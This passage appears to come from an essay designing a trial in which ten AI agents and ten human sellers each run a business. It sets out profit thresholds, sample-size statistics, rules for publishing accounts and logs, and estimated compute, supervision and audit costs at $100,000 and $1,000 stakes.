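The organizers pay for the agents' compute and supervision and the human sellers' wages from a separate fund, but subtract these costs when they calculate profit. Suppose a person earns $90,000 before her own pay of $80,000, and an agent earns $45,000 before $21,900 of compute and $10,400 of supervision. The person is twice as good at selling, but her business makes a profit of $10,000 and the agent's makes $12,700. The organizers should publish earnings both before and after these costs, because the earlier figure shows selling skill and the later one shows which business would survive.

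Three steps replace the single threshold. The table shows what an agent needs at each step, before compute and supervision costs, with a stake of $100,000 or $1,000.

| Step | Requirement | $100,000 stake | $1,000 stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers its compute | Profit in months four to six at least equals the compute bill | $5,460 | $1,365 |
| Stays profitable for a year | Profit over 12 months is higher than compute, supervision and lost interest together | $36,300 | $7,595 |
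| Grows tenfold | After two years, the business is worth ten times the stake plus two years of compute and supervision | $1,064,600 | $25,110 |

An agent that does nothing fails the first step, because it has a compute bill and no income. Fixing the months in advance prevents anyone from picking the best quarter afterwards. Tenfold growth in two years requires about 10 percent a month, which a good business is much more likely to manage than the 47 percent a month in Suleyman's six-month version. At least four of the ten agents would have to achieve that tenfold growth for luck to be an unlikely explanation.

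Agents and people who make a profit in the first year continue into the second. Ten of each is a small sample. If five people and three agents make a profit in the first year, we learn almost nothing, because a gap at least that large would occur about two-thirds of the time even if agents and people were equally good. If five people and no agents do, a gap at least that large would occur about 3 percent of the time under the same assumption. The size of each profit or loss would add a lot of information to these counts.

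Before the first sale, the organizers publish the number of runs, the model, its settings and its instructions. They keep the shops' names secret until the test ends so that nobody buys out of curiosity. Then they publish the accounts of all 20 businesses in equal detail, whether a business failed in its second month or made a million dollars. The accounts include refunds, complaints, advertising and hours of human help. The organizers also publish the agents' logs, with customers' personal details removed.

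### What would it cost?

The compute bill depends on how much the agent reads and writes. Suppose it takes 1,000 steps a day, reading 50,000 tokens and writing 500 at each step. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra's prices as $8 per million tokens of input, $40 per million of output, and $0.40 per million for input stored from earlier steps. If 95 percent of the input is stored, running the agent on Astra costs $59 a day. GPT-6.2 Sol's input and output prices are a quarter of Astra's, so it would cost about $15 a day if its discount for stored input is similar.

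These figures could easily be too low. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the cost of using the earlier Astra as a software engineer at just under $6 an hour, or just under $144 a day if it ran around the clock. Cost also depends on the effort setting. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that the average coding task cost $6.72 with Fable 5.2 at high effort and $44.70 at maximum effort, where it scored worse than it did one setting lower.

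The estimate uses Astra for the large trial and Sol for the small one. It assumes people earn $40 an hour and businesses lose half their stake on average. In the large trial, sellers work full time, each agent needs five hours of supervision a week, and each audit costs $15,000. In the small trial, sellers work ten hours a week, each agent needs one hour of supervision, and each audit costs $2,000.

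| First-year cost | $100,000 stakes | $1,000 stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for ten agents | $219,000 | $54,750 |
| Supervision of the agents | $104,000 | $20,800 |
| Audits of the agents' businesses | $150,000 | $20,000 |
| Stakes the agents lose | $500,000 | $5,000 |
| **Ten AI runs** | **$973,000** | **$100,550** |
| Pay for ten human sellers | $800,000 | $208,000 |
| Audits and lost stakes, human sellers | $650,000 | $25,000 |
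| **Whole trial** | **$2,423,000** | **$333,550** |

Cutting the stake by 99 percent cuts the trial's total cost by only 86 percent, because people and compute still cost money. In both versions, the human sellers cost more than the agents. Each agent that continues into a second year adds about $47,000 to the cost of the large trial and $10,000 to the cost of the small one, before counting anything it earns.

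A $1,000 version would leave out most of what Suleyman wanted to see. Few factories will make a new product for that amount, so the agents would mostly sell downloads and quick services, and the test wouldn't show whether they can deal with manufacturers or shipping. The agents would also have little chance to learn from their customers. Fable 5.2 spent $156 per sale in Make Me a Million-Bench. At that rate, $1,000 would pay for six sales, while $100,000 would pay for about 640, enough to compare several products and prices.

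The small version is also harder in one respect. To stay profitable for a year, an agent has to earn more than seven times its stake before deducting compute and supervision costs, compared with 36 percent of its stake in the large version. A capable agent could fail the small version because its business is too small to pay for supervision.

Running the small version first would still make sense, because it tests whether an agent can find strangers who will pay. But the decision to go on to $100,000 should depend on what each sale costs and earns, not on whether the agents covered their compute costs. Fable 5.2's sales brought in about $63 each. Unless practice or larger orders changed that, a stake a hundred times larger would only increase its losses.
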